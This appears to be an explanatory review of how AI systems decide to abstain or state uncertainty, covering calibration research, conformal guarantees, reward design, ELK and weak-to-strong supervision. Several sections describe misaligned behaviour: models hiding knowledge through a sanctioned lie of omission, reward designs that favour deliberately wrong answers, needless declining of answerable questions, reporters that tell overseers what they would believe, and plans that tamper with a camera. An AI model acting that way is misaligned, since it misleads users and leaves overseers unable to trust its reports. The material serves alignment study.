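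Expressing doubt in words has a similar benefit if the doubt is specific to the answer. A reader who sees "Probably 1987, but I may be confusing it with the sequel" can judge how likely an error is and knows what to check. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" at the end of every answer doesn't help the reader find errors, because hedging everything equally doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

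When a system is unsure what the user wants, it can ask. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York, say so, and offer to help with another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it may ask which of three teams they mean or cover all three. Stating an assumption helps the user catch a mistake before it does much harm, so the system can answer with less certainty than it would otherwise need.

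Guessing is riskier when a system takes actions than when it only writes answers. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that sends a text meant for the user's spouse to an ex, which can't be undone. The assistant should first look for the missing information in the context or in trusted sources, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. It can do the safe parts of the task while waiting for a reply.

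A system made of several AI agents creates another problem, because one agent's abstention may go to another agent instead of a person. Shopify's assistant has a coordinator, a powerful model that passes merchants' requests to smaller, specialised models called sub-agents. Suppose a merchant asks for a list of the shop's "best customers". A sub-agent might look up the customers who spent the most when the merchant meant those who order most often. Its query would run without errors and return a believable list, so the coordinator would have no sign of the mistake.

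A bare "I can't do that" would prevent the error but wouldn't help the coordinator decide what to do next. Xie and colleagues therefore trained sub-agents to stop and give one of four reasons, along with a short explanation:

| Reason for stopping | What the coordinator could do |
|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | Ask the merchant which meaning is right |
| Some necessary information is missing | Ask for that information |
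| The sub-agent lacks the required capability | Offer another way to do the task, or explain the limit |
| The request went to the wrong sub-agent | Send it to the right one |

The share of requests that received a correct response rose from 68.5% to 78.9%, a gain of about 416 of the 4,000 requests in the test. Of those 4,000, 476 called for abstention, so some of the gain may have come from better answers to ordinary requests. Its exact size is uncertain because an AI judge decided whether each response met the request, and the judge matched the experts' verdicts only 88.3% of the time. The result still shows that a company can add abstention to a working product without making its answers worse overall.

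### What developers ask of their models

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised, the assistant should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. But it should typically attempt a task and mention what would help it do better, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information it has. Kalai and colleagues cite the spec's position that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. This amounts to a penalty greater than 0 for wrong answers, which conflicts with the accuracy scores that OpenAI and other developers publish.

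Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and that deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy are dishonest. Neither company gives a numerical threshold, so the model has to judge how harmful an error would be in each conversation.

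These documents describe how developers want a model to behave, but the model may not behave that way. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's spec a "north star" and present tests of how well the company's models follow it.

Under OpenAI's spec, the assistant should pretend not to know something if a direct answer would reveal dangerous information or explicitly confidential instructions. In one example, a user describes a way of combining three chemicals and asks whether it has any known applications, hoping to confirm that it makes a weapon. The approved reply is that the assistant isn't aware of any. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission but accepts it because a refusal could confirm the user's guess.

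OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use, and the exception is understandable. But the exception makes abstention harder to interpret on dangerous subjects, where an overseer may most want to know what a model can do. A model that answers "I'm not aware of any" on these subjects may lack the knowledge, or it may be following instructions to hide it.

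## How can a system be trained to decline when it does not know?

To apply Chow's rule, a system needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Language models contain a good deal of information about that chance, but getting this information to affect their answers is difficult.

### What models can tell about their own knowledge

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated when they answered questions. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

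Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported much better calibration in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave a model a question with lettered options and read off the probability it assigned to each letter. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. Both fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing the given options seems to be easier for a model than recognising that none of them is right, and abstaining is more like the second task.

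For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to "true". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It became more useful when the prompt included examples or five of the model's own answers to the same question. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were then far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But models of every size were worse at judging answers from larger models than answers from smaller ones.

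RLHF appeared to ruin calibration, but raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order, largely repaired it on three tests. At the temperature Kadavath and colleagues used, 2.5, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes about 86% to 14%. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning may therefore have been partly reversible too, although Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier training could do damage that no such adjustment fixes.

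They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, a model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the researchers trained it to predict a probability of two thirds. They evaluated these predictions with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a question it can answer than to one it can't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The largest model reached 0.86 on new trivia questions, and its predictions were well calibrated.

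This ability carried over only partly to other tasks. On a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage, the model gave nearly every passage a low score, and AUROC was 0.61. Training on that task as well raised AUROC to 0.85. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model already ranked questions well (0.93), but its probabilities were very inaccurate, so a threshold of 75% could reject most of the questions it was able to answer.

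### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. The questions came from 20 datasets and covered six situations. Most of the examples here are invented.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? |
| The question assumes something false | How many eggs does a tiger lay? |
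| The answer may have changed since training | Who is the mayor of Leeds now? |
| The answer depends on the person | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
| The context lacks a necessary fact | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if nobody gives its weight? |
| The user's meaning is unclear | When did the war end? |

The main measure was abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing fact also counted as abstaining. Another model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

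Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference on average. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Accuracy and abstention rose together on incomplete mathematics problems, but more accurate models abstained less on questions with outdated answers.

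The researchers then compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The researchers had made some of the mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. For example, a problem might ask only "How many apples does Tom have left?" without the sentences about Tom's apples. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

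Raising one model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

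Kirichenko and colleagues tested models saved after each stage of training. They found that imitating good answers and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention. The exception was questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checked results, reduced abstention. If every training problem has an answer, this stage rewards guessing, as accuracy scores do.

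The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The evidence about training is more lasting because it comes from comparing versions of the same model. An instruction describing when to abstain also raised recall without making the models decline many more answerable questions, so part of the problem was that the models weren't using an ability they had.

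### Comparing several answers

A developer can look for uncertainty without changing the model, by asking the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and co-workers described in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>,

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a model answers ten times when a film came out. If all ten answers mean 1987, *H* is 0, even if one is "1987" and another is "It was released in 1987". If eight mean 1987 and two mean 1989, *H* is 0.50. If all ten give different years, *H* is 2.30. The system abstains when *H* is above a chosen level.

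Like other consistency checks, this method misses errors that the model makes every time. It can also fail to flag an answer that the model remembers but that the documents it was given don't support. For example, a model asked who heads a company may name the same former chief executive ten times, even though the documents never mention a chief executive.

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a model relies on the documents it is given. The system replaces the names in the question and the documents with invented ones, while keeping the relations between them. If "Ana Ruiz runs Procter & Gamble" becomes "Elian Voss runs Novacorp", a model that relies on the documents should answer "Elian Voss". The system does this three times and translates each answer back to the original names. With the default threshold, it abstains unless at least two of the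 three match its answer to the original question.

They compared this with other methods on GPT-5.1. The questions in HotpotQA have answers, while in FaithEval the documents don't support an answer, so the model should abstain. The error rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Method | HotpotQA: questions answered | HotpotQA: answers that are wrong | FaithEval: questions declined |
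|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 99.9% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Tell the model when to abstain | 98.0% | 6.7% | 38.7% |
| Compare repeated answers | 98.9% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Change the documents to estimate risk (RC-RAG) | 72.8% | 4.0% | 48.6% |
| Have a model judge whether the documents suffice | 85.7% | 8.8% | 70.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 99.7% | 5.8% | 70.1% |

RC-RAG had the lowest error rate on HotpotQA, but compared with Twin Worlds, it gave 24 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only about 3 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as eight right answers do good. Checking whether the documents contain enough information to answer worked about as well as Twin Worlds on FaithEval, but on HotpotQA this method withheld many answers and had a higher error rate among those it gave.

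Twin Worlds had the best balance in this comparison, but it needs four answers to each question instead of one. It works best on questions about named people, places or organisations. Replacing names does little to test an answer about whether a drug works or why a bridge collapsed.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

A threshold chosen by trial and error comes with no promise about future errors. Conformal methods choose it in a way that does. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply one to language models. The procedure, which *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) also sets out, works as follows:

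1. Collect questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions the system will face.
2. Have the model answer each question, and compute a confidence score, for example from how well repeated answers agree.
3. Mark an answer as wrong if its meaning doesn't match the known answer.
4. Find the lowest confidence threshold that lets few enough wrong answers through.
5. Decline every future question whose score is below that threshold.

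In the standard version of the calculation, with *n* calibration questions and a maximum error rate α, a threshold that lets *k* wrong answers through is acceptable if

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 questions and an α of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The probability that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, however good or bad the model is. A poor confidence score doesn't break this guarantee, but it makes the system decline more often.

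The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20 of every 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong, it meets the guarantee, but a quarter of the answers users receive are wrong. The guarantee also holds on average over possible calibration sets and questions, so the error rate on medical questions, for example, could exceed 5% if they are a small part of the mix.

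The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to come in any order. This assumption fails if a developer calibrates a system on trivia and customers then ask about tax law. The guarantee also applies only to errors as the matching step defines them, so the known answers and the judgement of whether two answers match need to be right.

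In experiments, the method kept the error rate below the chosen limit. It declined fewer questions than methods based on the model's raw probabilities on a dataset with long responses, and did about as well as those methods on short trivia answers.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to limit a different mistake, stopping on a question that has an answer. The method counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a model's reasoning and stops the model when their frequency exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers collect reasoning traces on well-posed problems and record the highest frequency in each trace. With 99 traces and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest of these values. The rule then stops the model on at most 5% of similar well-posed problems.

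Each guarantee covers only one kind of mistake, so developers still have to measure the other. A system can meet the limit on wrong answers by never answering, or the limit on needless stopping by never stopping. Xie and co-workers point out that real users' questions rarely satisfy exchangeability, so they tested their rules on problems unlike the calibration set.

### Reading the model's internal activity

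A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a question and predicts whether the model should answer. Developers train it on the numbers recorded for questions labelled answerable or unanswerable. A probe needs only one pass through the model, so it uses less computation than asking the model the same question repeatedly. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders, and it may fail on questions unlike the labelled ones.

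A model may answer a question even when its activity contains signs that the question has no answer. To find out why, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the model that decide whether to answer. They studied ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of an ordinary answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted, 97.6% of the time, whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

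The difference between the scores helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still favoured answering about 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Each layer of these models contains many components, which add their outputs to a running total that determines the next token. The researchers gave every component an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to make the model answer or abstain when it should, while also pushing all gates to close in one run and to open in another. Gates that stayed open despite the push to close identified components that promote answering, and gates that stayed closed despite the push to open identified components that promote abstention. The researchers call these components the commit-abstain circuit, which made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

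The components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstention mostly acted later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering that had built up.

Strengthening either group mainly exchanged one mistake for the other:

| | Declined answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answering components strengthened up to threefold | 21.0% | 41.8% |
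| Abstention components strengthened up to threefold | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Amplifying the answering components much more strongly nearly eliminated needless abstention. But amplifying the abstention components even a thousandfold didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

Surprisingly, when the researchers removed the components that promote answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. They also became worse at telling which questions they could answer. These components therefore also help the model recognise which questions it can answer, so a developer can't use them simply to turn answering on or off.

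Reading the circuit's activity worked better than strengthening or weakening the circuit. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the activity of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer. The network's decisions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own preference, and it declined 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32.0%. The choice of components mattered, since a network that read the same number of randomly chosen components was right only about 69% of the time. The best competing probe, HaMI, reached about 79% and beat the new network in some cases.

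Semantic entropy did little better than guessing in this comparison, at 55%. The test didn't suit it, because a model that gives the same invented answer every time, or says "I don't know" every time, has no spread in its answers for the method to measure. The comparison used only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't establish how well any of these methods catches a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

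### Training on "I don't know"

Developers can also train the model itself on examples of abstention. They usually ask it questions with known answers, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it to imitate the edited answers. The examples need to match what that particular model can answer. It may learn to withhold answers if the examples pair "I don't know" with questions it can answer, and to guess if they supply answers it has no basis for.

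A small share of the training data can be enough to shift a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed 2.5% of the examples used to train four small open models. They chose these examples using influence functions, which estimate how each example affects a given behaviour. Replacing the responses with abstentions made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with direct answers had the opposite effect. Both changes worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples. Deleting the selected examples or giving them more weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

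A model can learn what an abstention looks like by imitating examples, but imitation doesn't account for how bad a needless abstention is compared with an error. Reinforcement learning can account for this through the reward.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One approach has the model state its confidence along with its answer and rewards both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces such a method, RLCR, whose reward is

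*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer given with full confidence loses 1.

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The expected reward is

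*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores only 0.20. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference between *q* and *a*, the expected reward would be *q*(2*p* − 1). The model would then maximize its expected reward by claiming certainty about any answer that is more likely right than wrong, even one with a 51% chance of being right.

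An honest statement of confidence earns *p*² under RLCR, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. Not every proper scoring rule ensures this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns about the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. Adding it to the reward for correctness gives an honest model an average of

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

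This expected reward is negative when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is below about 65%. A model with a 50% chance could get a higher reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Even the Brier score has this problem if its weight is too high. If the weight were tripled, the same model would get an average reward of −0.25 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

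*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that poorly designed rewards lead models to sacrifice accuracy, mainly on harder questions. Among rewards that avoid this, some produce relatively overconfident models and others produce relatively underconfident ones. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on a combination of correctness and Brier score, and also uses the confidence that the model expresses in its reasoning.

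RLCR leaves the decision to abstain to whoever uses the answer, who can discard answers below whatever confidence the purpose requires.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Another approach rewards the model for declining. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to recognise questions that have no answer and explain what is missing. It first imitated about 4,600 worked examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

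| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

The model also earned a point for using the required format. A second model checked the explanations.

These rewards train a model to recognize questions that have no answer, which is a narrower skill than recognizing what it doesn't know. If a question has an answer, the model loses a point for saying "I don't know" but nothing for guessing wrong. To maximize its reward, a model that is sure an answer exists should therefore guess, even if it has no idea what the answer is. A model with no chance of answering correctly should abstain only if it is more than 50% sure that the question has no answer.

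Within that scope, the training worked well. On the researchers' own test, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. It also did better than much larger models that had no such training. Among ordinary Qwen models, the effect of size depended on the test. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

| Model | Abstain-Test | Abstain-QA | SelfAware |
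|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 9.4% | 30.0% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47.2% | 35.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 56.9% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| Abstain-R1, 3 billion | 68.1% | 40.1% | 91.4% |

Larger Qwen models declined more unanswerable questions on the first test, about the same number on the second and fewer on the third. Reasoning training didn't reliably help either, since DeepSeek-R1 declined fewer than DeepSeek-V3 on all three. But the SelfAware figures don't include how many answerable questions each model declined, so the smallest model's high score may partly reflect a tendency to decline questions of any kind.

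### Declining too much

The researchers also trained the 3-billion-parameter model in other ways, and their results show the drawbacks of each method. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published figures for the other two outcomes.

| Version of the model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
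| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Imitation only, with more examples | 47.1% | 28.8% | 24.1% | 78.4% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The model trained without a penalty for needless abstention declined over a third of the questions that had answers. It also made the fewest errors, so a developer who looked only at errors and unanswerable questions would have chosen it. With the penalty, the model gave 11 more right answers per 100 answerable questions, but also about 5 more wrong ones.

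Liang, Zhai and Kang say that Abstain-R1 keeps its performance on answerable questions, and it does beat the original model. But the version in the last row is a fairer comparison because it also had extra training, and it got 10 more questions right per 100 than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 gave up those 10 right answers and avoided slightly fewer than 10 wrong ones, so on answerable questions the trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right one does good. The gain on unanswerable questions is much larger.

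Including five examples in the prompt achieved a large part of the improvement without any training. Prompting is therefore a sensible first step for a developer who can't retrain a model.

### New subjects and search tools

Training a model to abstain often helps less when the questions differ from its training examples. On Abstain-Test, which comes largely from the same sources as its training examples, Abstain-R1 declined unanswerable questions at a rate 59 percentage points higher than the original model. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in its training, the gain was only 10 points. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that found models trained to abstain in one domain have trouble doing so in others.

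The network that reads the commit-abstain circuit transferred better. Without any training on the SelfAware dataset, it raised the average share of right decisions there from about 67% to 76%. This may be because it reads a signal the model already has, whereas training on examples may teach a model what unanswerable questions look like in one dataset.

Search tools can help a model answer questions, but they can also make it less likely to decline when it should. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the average share of answerable questions that the models got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that they declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

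One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. It declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points, and one declined slightly more often with search. For most of these models, search therefore did much more good than harm. The harm was greatest on questions with missing context. A search for "the capital of Georgia" returns pages about Atlanta or Tbilisi, but these don't indicate which Georgia the user meant.

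When the researchers let o4-mini search up to 19 times per question, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined kept falling. Models abstained more when the search results included a page saying that the answer was unknown, but people rarely write such pages.

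## Can a system's stated doubt be trusted on questions no one can check?

Training a model to abstain usually requires labels that separate right answers from wrong ones. On tasks that are hard to supervise, the overseers who provide these labels make systematic mistakes. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when the overseers will object, which may be a poor guide to when it is wrong.

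Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the correctness threshold is 75%. A model has an answer that is 30% likely to be correct but 85% likely to be approved, because overseers accept 95% of right answers and about 81% of wrong ones on questions like this. Under RLCR, the model scores best by stating its true chance of being marked correct. With these overseers, that chance is 85%, so the model gives the answer. Such answers average +0.40 points when scored by the overseers' marks and −1.80 when scored by actual correctness.

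The model would look perfectly calibrated if the same overseers tested it. They would approve 85 of every 100 answers like this one, as the model predicted, although only 30 are right. The model would also learn to withhold correct answers that its overseers don't believe. For example, physicists in 1880 could have trained a model to state with high confidence that the aether exists, and to abstain when the evidence was against it.

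Random labelling errors are easier to correct for than systematic ones. If overseers mislabel a random 10% of answers, an answer with a 75% chance of being right has a 70% chance of being approved. A developer who knows this can lower the threshold for answering from 75% to 70%, and the system will make the same decisions it would have made without the errors. Systematic errors can't be corrected this way, because two answers with the same chance of approval can have very different chances of being right.

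### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a more general form of this problem, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if a given plan were carried out. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted footage instead, and the system carries out plans that lead to footage they like. Some of those plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

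To predict the footage correctly after tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple scenarios where people can be sure of the answer. On these scenarios, a reporter that converts what the predictor represents into human terms (a direct translator) would do as well as one that works out what a person would believe after watching the footage (a human simulator).

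| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes it | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a fake image | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last case distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator. Both have the same loss if the training data leave that case out, but training favours the human simulator if the data include it with the viewer's label. The same applies to stated confidence. A direct translator would give the chance that the diamond is there, while a human simulator would give a viewer's confidence that it is, which requires no goal of deceiving anyone.

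Better labels solve only part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label what really happened. If the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator may exploit one that the viewers don't consider. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then give wrong answers in training, but one that simulates a person who checks for all 100 would still pass. It would fail later, when the system exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

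AI assistants could teach people more science to help them label harder cases. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. As long as the predictor contains something that people and their assistants haven't learned, a model trained to report what the predictor knows can pass training by simulating the best-informed person available.

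The counterexamples show that perfect answers in training can't settle which kind of reporter the developers have, but they don't show that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can construct a plausible failure, however unlikely. They find it plausible that a network would most naturally learn direct translation, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

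Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe one strategy, which rewards reporters for being sensitive to what is happening in the world. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the footage is identical, a human simulator must give the same answer in both. Those identical answers would expose a pure simulator, but a reporter that gives different answers could still be wrong in both worlds.

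### From easy questions to hard ones

The developers of the vault's reporter train it on questions that people can judge and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. The same approach could teach a model to abstain, if its ability to recognise its own mistakes carries over to harder questions. In the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, that ability carried over only partly from trivia to arithmetic.

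*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on simple true and false statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. The paper argues that such results may be too optimistic, because the usual test sets contain only questions with a definite answer that the model can give.

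In their own test, the researchers mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, wrong ones a low score, and opinions, which have no agreed truth value, a score in between. All the existing methods they tested, including a probe trained on simple comparisons of size, did significantly worse on this mix than on ordinary datasets. The mathematics was easy enough for the researchers to know every answer, so the methods failed under favourable conditions.

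### Weak supervisors and strong students

Even if every available label is flawed, a capable model might learn what the labels are meant to capture without learning their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small models in place of human overseers. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes their measure, the performance gap recovered, as

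PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model is right 70% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 80% of the time, and the large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time. The PGR is then 50%. A PGR of 0% means that the large model does no better than the small model that supervised it, and 100% means that the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

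The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. They classified text in 22 standard datasets, solved chess puzzles and predicted which ChatGPT responses people preferred.

| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Above 20% even for very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, at the widest gap |
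| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Higher when models of intermediate size passed labels up in steps |
| Predicting human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the text of the responses |

The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the results were weakest on preference prediction, the task closest to training a chatbot with RLHF.

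A high PGR can also hide errors that the supervisor would miss. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 30 wrong. The student copies 15 of those errors and makes 5 others. It is right 80% of the time, but the supervisor would accept 15 of its 20 errors, a false positive rate of 75%. The supervisor would also reject 15 of the student's correct answers. Burns and colleagues found that when students were trained simply on weak labels, their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they must have copied some of the errors.

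For text classification, the most successful change was an extra training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. The student then copied fewer errors from the labels. But increasing a model's confidence may not help it decide when to abstain, and PGR based on accuracy doesn't measure whether the student's confidence is justified.

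Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisors' errors. On text classification, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment required the correct labels. The researchers also checked their methods against correct labels repeatedly during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the text datasets for later tests. A developer working on questions nobody can answer would have no correct labels for choosing when to stop or for checking methods.

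Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may make the problem look easier than it is. Larger students copied fewer of the small models' errors, perhaps because those errors are hard to imitate. Human errors may be much easier to imitate, because language models learn from human writing. The students had also probably seen material much like the test questions during pretraining, whereas a future model's most advanced knowledge might not appear in any human text.

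Later work reinforces the concern about wide gaps. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, on an image classification benchmark, PGR was high when the supervisor was nearly as accurate as the student's ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on both the student's accuracy and its calibration, and concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated. This is a serious obstacle to trusting stated doubt on hard-to-supervise tasks, because overseers are neither accurate nor well calibrated on them.

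### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Some methods avoid flawed labels by using none. In the earliest of these, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's beliefs in its internal activity. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. It has four steps:

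1. Write each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's internal activity for both versions, and subtract the average for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't themselves stand out.
3. Use a simple probe to turn each recording into a probability that the statement is true, *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>.
4. Adjust the probe to make this loss as small as possible on average:

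(*p*<sub>yes</sub> + *p*<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)².

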